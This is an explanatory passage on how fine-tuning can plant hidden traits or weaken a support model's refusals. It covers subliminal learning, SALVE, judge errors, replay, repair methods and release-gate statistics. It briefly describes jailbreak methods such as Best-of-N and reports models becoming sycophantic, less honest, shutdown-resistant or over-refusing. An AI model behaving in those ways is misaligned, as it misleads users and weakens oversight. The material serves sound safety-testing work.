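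A small adapter is a form of regularisation, which restricts how freely a model can fit its training data. In these experiments regularisation made unintended changes larger, although engineers might expect it to limit them. Penalties on large weight changes and more varied data strengthened the transfer, as did a higher beta in DPO on selected pairs. The model barely picked up the trait at a beta of 0.02 and picked it up more strongly at 0.16 than at 0.04. This makes beta harder to choose, because a higher value should limit the growth of an ordinary bias in the ratings, as in the earlier calculations about sycophancy.

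Feng and colleagues suggest that a liking for cats is a simple change to a model, and that restricted training favours simple changes over memorising thousands of examples. This explanation hasn't been established, and more complicated traits may behave differently. For each setting, they also reported the result from the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical run. The DPO tests used a 1-billion-parameter model, and the trait tested was a love of owls.

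A dataset that was harmless in one training run may change a model's behaviour in another. If the shop had tested its pairs while training all the weights and later switched to training only a small adapter to save money, it would need to test them again. On a hosted service, it might not know which settings applied. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* notes that OpenAI, for example, doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

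### Putting a dataset's effect into words

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, present SALVE, a method to look for such traits before training. It searches for a system message that would make a model likely to produce the data. If the best message for the shop's file turned out to be "always agree with the customer", the shop would have a warning that it couldn't get from any single pair.

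SALVE first puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system message would go. It keeps the model's weights fixed and tunes the vectors to make the answers in the dataset as probable as possible. People can't read these vectors, so SALVE then prompts the model to write out its system message in words. The model often replies with a stock phrase, so SALVE builds the message one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best fit the data. For preference pairs, it searches for the message that gives the lowest DPO loss.

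SALVE produced 20 messages from number sequences written by teacher models that had been told to love one of four animals, and 18 named the right animal. Seven other search methods never named it, though an older method that also puts learned vectors into words did so 17 times. SALVE could also name the animal when training on the data hadn't changed the student model. This is useful because Feng and colleagues' results suggest that different training settings might have brought the trait out.

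Hu and colleagues then tested preference pairs that they had selected to make models sycophantic or misaligned. They ran SALVE three times on each of five models, and a judge model checked whether another model could predict the trait from each message. For almost every model, at least one run produced a message that clearly revealed the trait. Messages from randomly chosen pairs almost never did, so false alarms seem rare.

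The messages can include invented details. One from the sycophancy data promised only compliments, then warned that the assistant was "very judgmental about carbs". SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers created the preference by altering the teacher's internal activity instead of instructing it, and named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs.

All these datasets were built to carry a trait, and Hu and colleagues leave cases like the Olmo 3 pairs to future work. A single message also tends to describe only a dataset's most prominent effect. For the shop's file, the message would probably be "you are a polite support assistant", even if the model also learned from the pairs to give in to mistaken customers.

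### What reading the pairs can rule out

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 small SFT datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways their contents don't suggest. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. They measured how well people can predict these effects by reading the data.

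Machine learning researchers looked at 64 of the datasets and tried to pick each one's side effect from a list of eight. In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check picked an effect that the dataset really had. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets had several effects. A leading language model scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", an effect that two-thirds of the datasets had. When only the effect that each dataset was built to produce counted as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the model 57% and guessing 12.5%.

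Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so people would probably predict the effects of ordinary data better. The datasets contained no preference pairs, many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training. However, the participants chose from a list of eight possibilities, which someone checking a real dataset would not have. Ye and colleagues also mention a real case in which a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it less honest, which Anthropic discovered only after deployment.

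Reading the pairs is still worth the shop's time. A reader can find a false promise of a refund, a refusal marked as the worse answer or instructions for defeating the lid lock, and a filter can then remove similar pairs. Counting how often a feature appears in chosen and rejected answers can reveal an imbalance that no single pair shows. But both checks can miss a trait that comes from a slight tendency across thousands of pairs, and deleting the most suspicious pairs may not remove it.

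To guard against such a trait, the shop needs to know which models wrote and judged the answers. It also needs to measure the trait, as far as its tests can detect it, in those models and in the one it trains. If a commercial model wrote the chosen replies, an employee could ask that model how long after purchase the shop replaces faulty goods, tell it that its correct answer is wrong, and count how often it backs down.

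## Whether ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety, and why studies disagree, 2025 to 2026

SFT on the kitchen shop's support tickets could weaken the model's refusals, even though the tickets contain nothing dangerous. In October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model gave more harmful answers after training on harmless, widely used datasets, although training on harmful examples did more damage.

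Later studies have mostly confirmed that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but they disagree about how much, and some found that it made a model safer. They disagree partly because the effect varies between models and datasets, and partly because of how it is measured, since a different random seed, set of test prompts or judge model can be enough to change a study's conclusion.

### The same training with a different seed

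Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested details that most papers treat as unimportant. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on versions of two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, that had no questions about safety and contained 14,624 examples each. They repeated each run with five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made during training), making five passes through the data each time and saving a checkpoint after each pass. With some extra runs, this gave them 150 checkpoints.

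The researchers gave each checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and used a judge model to count how many the checkpoint fulfilled. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

| Change | Effect on the share of unsafe requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Testing the same model again | Varied from test to test, usually more after fine-tuning |
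| A different training seed | Up to 9 percentage points |
| A temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 | Higher on average for Llama, no clear change for Mistral |
| More passes through the data | Rose or stayed level |
| Training on the model's own answers | Much lower than with the datasets' answers |

The 9-point gap occurred with Llama after four passes through Dolly, when one seed could give a score of 73% and another 82%, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. A developer who trained one model with a new safety method and one without it could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the method. Even a single model was inconsistent. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, one checkpoint rebuked the user in one test and wrote the insult in another.

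In this study, all the open models fulfilled many more unsafe requests after training on the datasets' answers, so only the size of the effect was in doubt. However, the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, while the names and links it gives are for the plain pretrained versions. If the team used those versions, some of the increase may have come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind.

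For the last row of the table, the researchers kept the datasets' questions but trained Llama on its own answers. On Dolly's questions, the model was slightly safer than the original after one pass and slightly less safe by the end of training. The training procedure itself therefore did little harm, and most of the loss of safety came from what was new in the datasets' answers.

GPT-4o mini became safer on average after the same kind of training, though OpenAI's safeguards for fine-tuned models may have hidden any damage. The fine-tuned model still wrote a death threat about voting, something Fraser and colleagues hadn't seen the original model do. A model can refuse more often and still give worse answers when it doesn't refuse.

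### Benchmarks that disagree and one-letter replies

A year later, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), by a team with several of the same members, proposed choosing training settings as a developer would, by how well the model learns its task. The team trained four chat models on tasks whose answers a program can check. They tried four LoRA settings for each task and picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. They then gave it 1,840 harmful requests from four sources and used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, to flag harmful replies. The table gives the percentage flagged.

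| Training task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false questions (BoolQ) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases, mostly by a few points, and fell in the other five. Qwen 4B, which started with the highest rate, improved on three of the four tasks.

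The two largest increases, both on ARC, are misleading. Fine-tuning on ARC trains a model to answer with a single letter, and the Qwen models also did this when given harmful requests. Llama Guard flagged many of those letters as unsafe. BoolQ caused a similar problem. One Llama model answered a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder with "FALSE", which gives no useful help.

The shop could run into this if it trained a model to sort messages by department, with R for returns and D for deliveries. The model might answer "R" when asked how to defeat the lid lock on a pressure cooker, and a safety test might count that as a harmful reply. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model. A very high value suggests that the replies may be nonsense.

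The choice of benchmark could also reverse a result. After training on school maths, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on requests taken from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Two judges could disagree too. Between the first and fifth passes of training Llama 1B on Alpaca, the share of replies that Llama Guard flagged fell, but compliance rose according to SORRY-Bench's own judge. Both results may be right, because SORRY-Bench's judge measures compliance, while Llama Guard assesses harm.

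The results also differ from those of the 2025 study on the effect of longer training. In the later study, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then declined, whereas Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery. The later study used a learning rate ten times as high, mostly different models and a different main judge, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

### False alarms from judge models

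Judges also misread fluent replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often this happens when someone tries to get round a model's training. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both directly and through four automated attacks. A judge called StrongREJECT flagged replies as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

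People judged only 1,437 of the replies harmful, or about 22%, although the paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong counts. The researchers also tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another. HarmBench's own classifier scored 45% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's replies to direct requests and 58% on a larger Gemma model's, so using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

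Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake. False alarms also changed the ranking of the attacks. Best-of-N, an attack that tries a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes to the spelling, gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of any attack, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful.

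People rated only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which leaves out most plain refusals, the easiest replies to judge. These figures therefore don't mean that judges get half of all replies wrong, and the study doesn't measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. The raters also counted a willing answer as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a judge that looks for usable instructions will disagree with them.

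A judge that is right most of the time can still flag more harmless replies than harmful ones. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 replies, of which 40 are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others is right about 95% of the time. But it flags 36 harmful replies and 48 harmless ones, so the shop would measure a harmful rate of 8.4% instead of 4%. If the judge made the same mistakes before and after fine-tuning, they would largely cancel out when the shop compared the two rates. They may not cancel out, because training changes how a model writes, and the one-letter replies are an extreme example of this.

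### Differences between models and datasets

Measurement problems can't explain all of the variation. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing this kind of damage. They trained four chat models on up to five kinds of harmless data, with one pass over the data each time, and averaged the refusal rates from seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in this average in percentage points.

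| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Fine-tuning on general instructions did a lot of damage to every model, and fine-tuning on maths did little to any of them. The effect of fine-tuning on code ranged from almost nothing to a near-total loss of refusals. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes are weak evidence, but a different seed is unlikely to explain a fall of 64.5 points.

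The averages hide large differences between the benchmarks. After medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of HarmBench's requests and 22.1% of AdvBench's. A developer that required a 75% refusal rate before release would have passed the model on HarmBench and failed it on AdvBench.

General damage to the model is not a sufficient explanation for why fine-tuning weakens refusals. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested this explanation with models trained on harmless data in several languages. In one run, the full fine-tuning update raised the share of Korean replies marked harmful by 14.1 percentage points. Two random changes to the weights, as large as the real update, moved it by only 0.3 points in either direction. Applying a quarter of the real update raised the harmful share by 4.0 points with no detectable fall in the task score. Another model got better at summarising news,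 the task it was training for, but its share of harmful Korean replies still rose by 4.5 points.

Fine-tuning can also improve or worsen other kinds of behaviour. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training on code increased a model's stereotype bias and training on medical questions made another less truthful, but in a third setting the behaviour under test improved. The paper proposes choosing training examples that help with the task and have little effect on the behaviour a developer wants to protect. In the medical case, this reduced accuracy somewhat, because most of the examples that taught medicine also affected truthfulness.

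### SFT, DPO or both

All the fine-tuning studies above used SFT, and there is much less evidence on how each stage of a two-stage pipeline affects safety. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, compared the stages on OPT-350M, a Meta model with 350 million parameters and no safety training. The training data was HH-RLHF, and a reward model scored the replies to 50 harmful prompts and 50 ordinary ones.

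| Training | Harmless replies | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT then DPO | 44% | 66% |

According to the abstract, the combination of SFT and DPO did best on every measure, but SFT alone had a higher harmlessness rate, by only two replies out of 50. The combination also had the lowest average score on the harmful prompts, below even the untrained model, though all four averages were within 0.16 of each other on a scale that ran from about −10 to +3.

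The comparison was also uneven, because SFT made two passes through the data, while DPO made one and trained only a small adapter. Pant set the thresholds for "harmless" and "helpful" after looking at sample scores, and the reward model had been trained on HH-RLHF. The untrained model sometimes gave empty or irrelevant replies, which are hard to score for safety. The results are therefore very weak evidence about modern chat models, and they can't show whether DPO weakens refusals that a developer has already trained in, because this model had none.

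The evidence from larger models is mixed. As described earlier, DPO made Tülu 3 easier to jailbreak but slightly raised the safety score of an Olmo 3 model. The order of the stages matters to the shop because DPO uses the SFT model as its reference. If SFT on old tickets has weakened the refusals, a high beta will keep the final model close to that weakened version. The shop should run its safety tests on the original model, again after SFT and again after DPO, to find out which stage to fix.

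### Mixing safety examples back in

One remedy is to include some safety examples in the new training data, a technique called replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested it on chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained each model on three tasks in turn (code, German summaries and science questions), in all six possible orders. The shop's monthly runs would form a similar sequence if each started from the previous month's model.

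Without replay, every sequence left the model more willing to answer HarmBench's requests, which the researchers put directly, with no jailbreak. Across the six orders, the average attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The order made a big difference. Llama's rate right after training on science questions was 10.4% when those questions came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last.

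For replay, the researchers added 500 examples to the 5,000 for each task: 350 harmful requests with refusals, and 150 harmless requests, worded to look suspicious, with helpful answers. They trained on these examples using either ordinary SFT, in which the model imitates the stored answers, or distillation, in which the model learns to give each token the same score as the original chat model did. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Refuses harmless" is the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

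| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: refuses harmless | Llama: attack success | Llama: refuses harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks + imitation | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks + distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks + both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

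Imitation almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless prompts. These prompts were unusually difficult, so ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals. On an easier set of harmless prompts, imitation raised Llama's refusal rate from 4.8% to 24.9%.

Distillation mostly preserved the original model's behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the difficult harmless ones. The "tasks only" row shows that fine-tuning had made both models refuse fewer harmful and harmless requests. Llama made far fewer wrongful refusals, which a developer who measured only helpfulness would have seen as an improvement.

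Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so they didn't reveal these differences. A replay set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reduced Mistral's wrongful refusals by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, and raised attack success by 1 to 6 points. The shop could adjust this ratio to suit its customers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used automated judges throughout and didn't have people check them.

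### Methods from continual learning

Replay comes from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared six methods from this field. They did their own safety training on a pretrained Llama 2 7B model, using 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned the model on harmless data. Some of the results are below.

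| Method | How it protects safety | Attack success after maths | Attack success after code | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | No protection | 66.0% | 46.4% | 24.8 |
| DER | Distillation on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.0 |
| A-GEM | Alters any update that conflicts with the stored safety examples | 0.9% | 0.4% | 22.6 |
| LwF | Keeps the network's internal representations of the new data close to their old values | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4 |
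| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from safety training and task training | 16.0% | 9.3% | 22.8 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety | 44.8% | 8.7% | 23.8 |

The two methods in the table that store safety examples worked best, but they lowered maths scores by two or three points. DER also kept the attack success rate low when a tenth of the maths data was harmful, at 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50. However, it refused 14.4% of harmless prompts in that test, compared with 1.3% for ordinary SFT. LwF, which needs no stored examples, was about as safe as DER and refused only 3.0% of harmless prompts, but its attack success rate rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the data was harmful.

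The later study used the same distillation method, DER, and Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. The results are compatible because distillation preserves whatever behaviour the model starts with. Alssum and colleagues had just trained their model to refuse, whereas the Mistral chat model answered 52.1% of HarmBench's requests before any fine-tuning.

The starting model may also explain why fine-tuning on maths weakened safety so much here but hardly at all in Seth and colleagues' tests. A short round of safety training on 10,000 examples is probably easier to undo than the training developers give their chat models. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different amounts of data, numbers of passes and safety benchmarks.

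### Repairing a finished model

If the shop has already trained its model, it can try to repair the weights. One method, task arithmetic, subtracts the original chat model's weights from those of a copy given extra safety training. It then adds some or all of the difference to the fine-tuned model, which takes seconds. SafeTune makes the safer copy by running DPO on HH-RLHF.

Seth and colleagues compared this with two slower approaches. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning and removes the parts of each update that conflict with safety. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the finished model to avoid harmful answers. The table gives average refusal rates.

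| Model and training | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Several of the repaired models refused far more often than the original chat models, whose average refusal score was about 80%. Given what happened with replay, this may not be an improvement. The average covers only harmful requests, and Seth and colleagues warn that it doesn't show whether a model refuses sensibly or indiscriminately. Another repair method, SCRUB, reduced a model's maths score to zero.

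The right strength for task arithmetic is hard to guess in advance. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on 8,000 medical consultations cut its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. Task arithmetic at a fifth of full strength raised the rate to 72.0%. In a separate run, task arithmetic at full strength left the model refusing only 13.5% of requests and ruined its medical knowledge.

SafeLoRA has the most contradictory results of these methods. It compares a chat model's weights with those of its pretrained version and treats the difference as the direction of safety. If a fine-tuning update points too far from that direction, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it cut harmful replies from 6.9% to 3.2% in Llama 8B after maths training, with almost no loss of accuracy. But in Qwen 8B, after science training, their most accurate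 SafeLoRA checkpoint gave more harmful replies than ordinary LoRA (9.7% against 5.7%) and was slightly less accurate.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that SafeLoRA roughly halved Llama's attack success rate but raised wrongful refusals from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same threshold, it made Mistral slightly less safe. In one Mistral sequence, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered attack success from 77.5% to 50.4%. Papers that tested only one of these models, or only one threshold, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether SafeLoRA works.

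General safety tests can also miss the damage that matters most to a business. In another of Seth and colleagues' cases, a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions lost only 4 points on general refusal tests. But when testers tried to get it to discriminate between loan applicants, it never refused, and 96% of its replies cited a protected characteristic such as sex or religion. The original model cited one in 67% of its replies. The best combination of repairs lowered the fine-tuned model's rate only to 83%.

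### What a comparison must hold fixed

To test whether adding replay to its monthly run makes the model safer, the shop should train versions with and without replay from the same starting model, using the same tickets in the same order. Adding 500 safety examples also adds training steps, which might themselves affect the result. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado checked this with a control run that had the same number of steps as replay but learned nothing from the safety examples. Its average attack success rate was within 3.3 points of ordinary training, so the extra steps explained little of the improvement from replay.

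Both versions also have to be good at the job. A method that hardly changes the model will preserve its refusals, but the assistant won't have learned the returns policy. The shop should tune each version on refund questions first, then compare the safety of versions with similar accuracy. If one version can't reach that accuracy, the shop should treat this as a drawback of its method.

The tests need to use the same requests, system message, temperature and version of the judge for both models and the original model. At least some of the requests should be about the shop's own products. The tests should also include harmless requests, to catch excessive refusals. Someone should read a sample of replies from each model, including ones the judge passed, to find nonsense, false alarms and harmful answers that the judge missed.

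Finally, the shop should train each version several times, and changing only the seed may not be enough. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results for one task order varied little across three seeds, with standard deviations of at most 2.5 points. But when the order changed, Llama's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. If the shop can train each version only once, it shouldn't conclude much from a gap of 9 points, because Fraser and colleagues got a gap that large by changing only the seed.

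## What an automated safety test can and cannot detect, 2026

After each monthly training run, the kitchen shop has to decide whether to replace the old model with the new one. With a release gate, a script makes this decision from test results, usually while nobody is watching. Gates are good at detecting a large drop in refusals on anticipated requests, but much worse at detecting failures that are rare, arise in long conversations or have no test written for them. Even on anticipated requests, a few hundred prompts are often too few to distinguish a slightly less safe model from one that is just as safe.

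### A release gate, step by step

Suppose the shop's gate contains 400 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones worded to look suspicious. The script runs the gate after every training job and whenever anyone edits the system message, the chat template or the temperature, because each of these edits can change the replies even though the weights stay the same.

The test should use the live assistant's settings. A test at a temperature of zero, for example, could miss a harmful reply that customers sometimes get at a higher temperature. If a prompt draws a harmful reply 10% of the time, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one, compared with 10% for a single run.

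Next the script scores the replies, usually with a judge model. These models make enough mistakes that someone should read the replies they flag and a sample of those they pass.

The shop then needs to set thresholds before anyone sees the results, for example at most 8 harmful answers to the 400 harmful requests and at most 10 refusals of the 200 harmless ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends writing down in advance which results block a release and which only require a review, because otherwise even well-designed tests may have no effect on the release.

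The script also runs the last accepted model on the same prompts with the same judge. But if the shop compares each model only with the previous one and allows a loss of one percentage point, the refusal rate could fall by twelve points in a year without any model failing the gate. Also comparing each model with a fixed early version would prevent this.

If the new model fails the safety test, the old one stays live, and the script saves the replies and alerts an engineer. The engineer should find the cause before training again with another seed, and should count every attempt, because each retry is another chance for an unsafe model to pass by luck. If that chance is 20% per attempt, at least one of five attempts will pass about 67% of the time.

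### OpenAI's 13 categories

The check that OpenAI runs on fine-tuned models is a simple gate of this kind. It starts when a training job finishes and covers 13 categories of harmful output:

- hate, threatening hate and threatening harassment
- violence
- sexual content, and separately sexual content involving minors
- instructions for self-harm, and statements of intent to self-harm
- help with illicit acts
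- propaganda
- advice that breaks OpenAI's policies
- sensitive data and highly sensitive data

A model has to meet a separate threshold in each category, which is sensible because an average can hide a serious problem. If the failure rate rose from zero to 26% in one category and stayed at zero in the other twelve, the average would rise by only two percentage points.

OpenAI tells the customer which categories failed and suggests using its Model Spec to find ideas for extra training data. It doesn't publish the test's thresholds or number of examples, which makes it harder for customers to train a model just to pass, but also means they can't tell how much a pass means. None of the listed categories covers excessive refusal, flattery or a false promise of a refund.

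### Frozen suites and partial reruns

A business has to write tests for its own rules. The regression suite in the January 2026 *Risk-based test framework* combines a few important cases about facts, forbidden advice, privacy and bias. The questions stay fixed, so a change in the score reflects a change in the assistant.

Some of the framework's tests need no judge model. To test privacy, engineers put fictitious names and addresses into the assistant's documents, then try to extract them. If the shop invents a customer called Mrs Pemberton and her address appears in a stranger's conversation, the assistant has failed the test. The framework is a proposal that draws on experience with clinical research software, so it offers little evidence about how many faults its tests would catch.

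A fixed set of tests also becomes outdated as people find new attacks. The framework recommends that testers regularly look for new attacks and turn the successful ones into permanent tests. The shop could keep its original 600 prompts unchanged, run both the old and new models on the added prompts, and report those results separately.

Rerunning every test can be slow when each one is a long task. Muse and colleagues designed CASPER for this situation and tried it on a coding agent that fixes reported bugs. They sorted 500 tasks into 52 to 60 groups, using logs of how the old version had worked, such as how much of its effort went into testing. The old version usually solved nearly all the tasks in a group or nearly none. After a change, engineers run one to four tasks from each group on the new version. A classifier then uses the logs to predict which groups the new version does worse on,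 so engineers can examine those first.

CASPER's rankings were 8 to 49% better than a random order at putting the worsened groups near the top. Most of the benefit required several tasks per group; the improvement was 8 to 34% with one task from each group and 37 to 46% with four. Running four tasks from each of the 52 groups means running 208 of the 500 tasks and skipping a little over half.

An overall score can improve even when results for some groups get worse. In the same experiments, switching to a model from another family raised the share of solved tasks from 56.4% to 63.4%, but 13 of the 52 groups got worse. Some of those 13 declines are probably noise, because the study counted any rise in a group's failure rate, and a group in which the old version solved everything could only stay level or decline.

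Muse and colleagues tested only coding tasks, and a one-line refusal doesn't produce a long log for a classifier to analyse. The shop's 600 short prompts also take little compute to run, so it has little reason to skip any.

### Promptfoo and the closure of Evals

A company that fine-tuned with OpenAI could keep its tests there too, in a product called Evals. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that existing tests would become read-only on 31 October and that Evals would shut down on 30 November. In a guide published the same day, OpenAI (2026) recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source testing program. Users keep their Promptfoo tests in a configuration file beside their code and can run them in continuous integration (CI).

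The guide describes rebuilding each test by hand. It warns that some scores may differ between the two systems, and that customers should validate any rebuilt judge before using it to decide whether a model has got worse. If the shop changed its testing software and its model in the same month, it would also need to run the old model through the new tests to tell which change had moved the score.

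Promptfoo can also generate attacks, a practice known as red teaming. A "plugin" writes one kind of harmful or manipulative request, and a "strategy" presents the request in a way that is harder to refuse. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, and Promptfoo's *Getting started* tells users who are in doubt to stick with the "Default" preset. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, a user who changes nothing gets:

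| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Requests per plugin | 5 |
| Strategies | The plain request, and two kinds of automated jailbreak |
| Language | English |
| Limit to particular legal or security standards | None |

Five requests can reveal a glaring weakness but are too few to measure a failure rate. If a model passes all five, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Promptfoo advises users to send more requests for the plugins that matter most. It also advises testing in other languages, because many models are less well protected outside English.

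The optional tests are closer to what the shop needs. They include plugins for refund abuse and price manipulation, and a user can write a custom policy in plain words. One of Promptfoo's examples forbids refunds outside the published return window without a manager's exception code, which is almost the same rule that the customer with the 40-day-old mixer would test. The "retry" strategy adds previously failed cases to later runs, so the tests can grow into a regression suite.

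By default, one setting selects a single model to write the attacks and grade the replies. If that model doesn't recognise a kind of harm, it may neither write requests for it nor notice it in a reply. To compare two candidates, the shop should generate the attacks once and test both with the same file.

### How many prompts a gate needs

If the new model's true failure rate were 3%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of giving no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests. A test with that result is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 3%, but a rate of 1% or 2% remains quite possible. For larger tests, dividing three by the number of prompts gives roughly the equivalent limit, so the rate could still be 0.3% after 1,000 prompts with no harmful answers.

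This calculation treats the prompts as a random sample of the harmful requests that customers will send. A hand-written list isn't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The shop's gate allows 8 harmful answers in 400, or 2%. Its chance of passing a model depends on the model's true rate:

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 59% |
| 3% | 15% |
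| 4% | 2% |

A model exactly at the permitted rate fails the test about two times in five. If the shop wants to accept models at 2%, it needs a somewhat higher threshold, which will also let more models at 3% pass.

Comparing two models takes more prompts, because chance affects both results. A standard formula gives the number needed for each model as

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

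where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equally safe models, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 2% and 4%, the answer is about 1,140 prompts per model. With only 400 prompts each, the chance of detecting that the new model is twice as likely to give a harmful answer is about 38%.

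Testing both models on the same prompts can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. If the new model fails on every prompt that the old one failed on, plus another 2% of the prompts, about 400 prompts would give the same 80% chance of detecting the increase. Real models' failures overlap less neatly, so the number needed will usually be between 400 and the number needed when each model gets different prompts. Running 100 prompts ten times each is not equivalent to running 1,000 different prompts, because repetition measures only how often the model fails on those 100.

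Adding more checks creates the opposite problem. Suppose a gate has 13 independent checks, as many as OpenAI has categories, and each wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹³ = 0.49

so the gate would reject a sound model about half the time. Keeping the overall rate at 5% would mean reducing each check's false alarms to about 0.4%, and each check would then miss more real declines unless it had more prompts. OpenAI doesn't publish the false alarm rates of its own checks, and related categories such as hate and threatening hate are unlikely to be independent, so its real figure may be quite different.

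Rare failures are the hardest to measure. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 prompts. If the shop receives 20,000 messages a month, its customers would encounter the failure about twice a month. Testers can improve their odds by choosing prompts on which they expect failures to be common, but this only works if they know which kinds of prompts cause the failure.

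### What a gate catches

| Failure | Does a gate catch it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lost refusals on known requests | Yes, if the loss is large | The suite contains the requests, and the old model's results are available |
| Excessive refusal | Only with harmless test requests | Refusing everything gives a perfect score on harmful ones |
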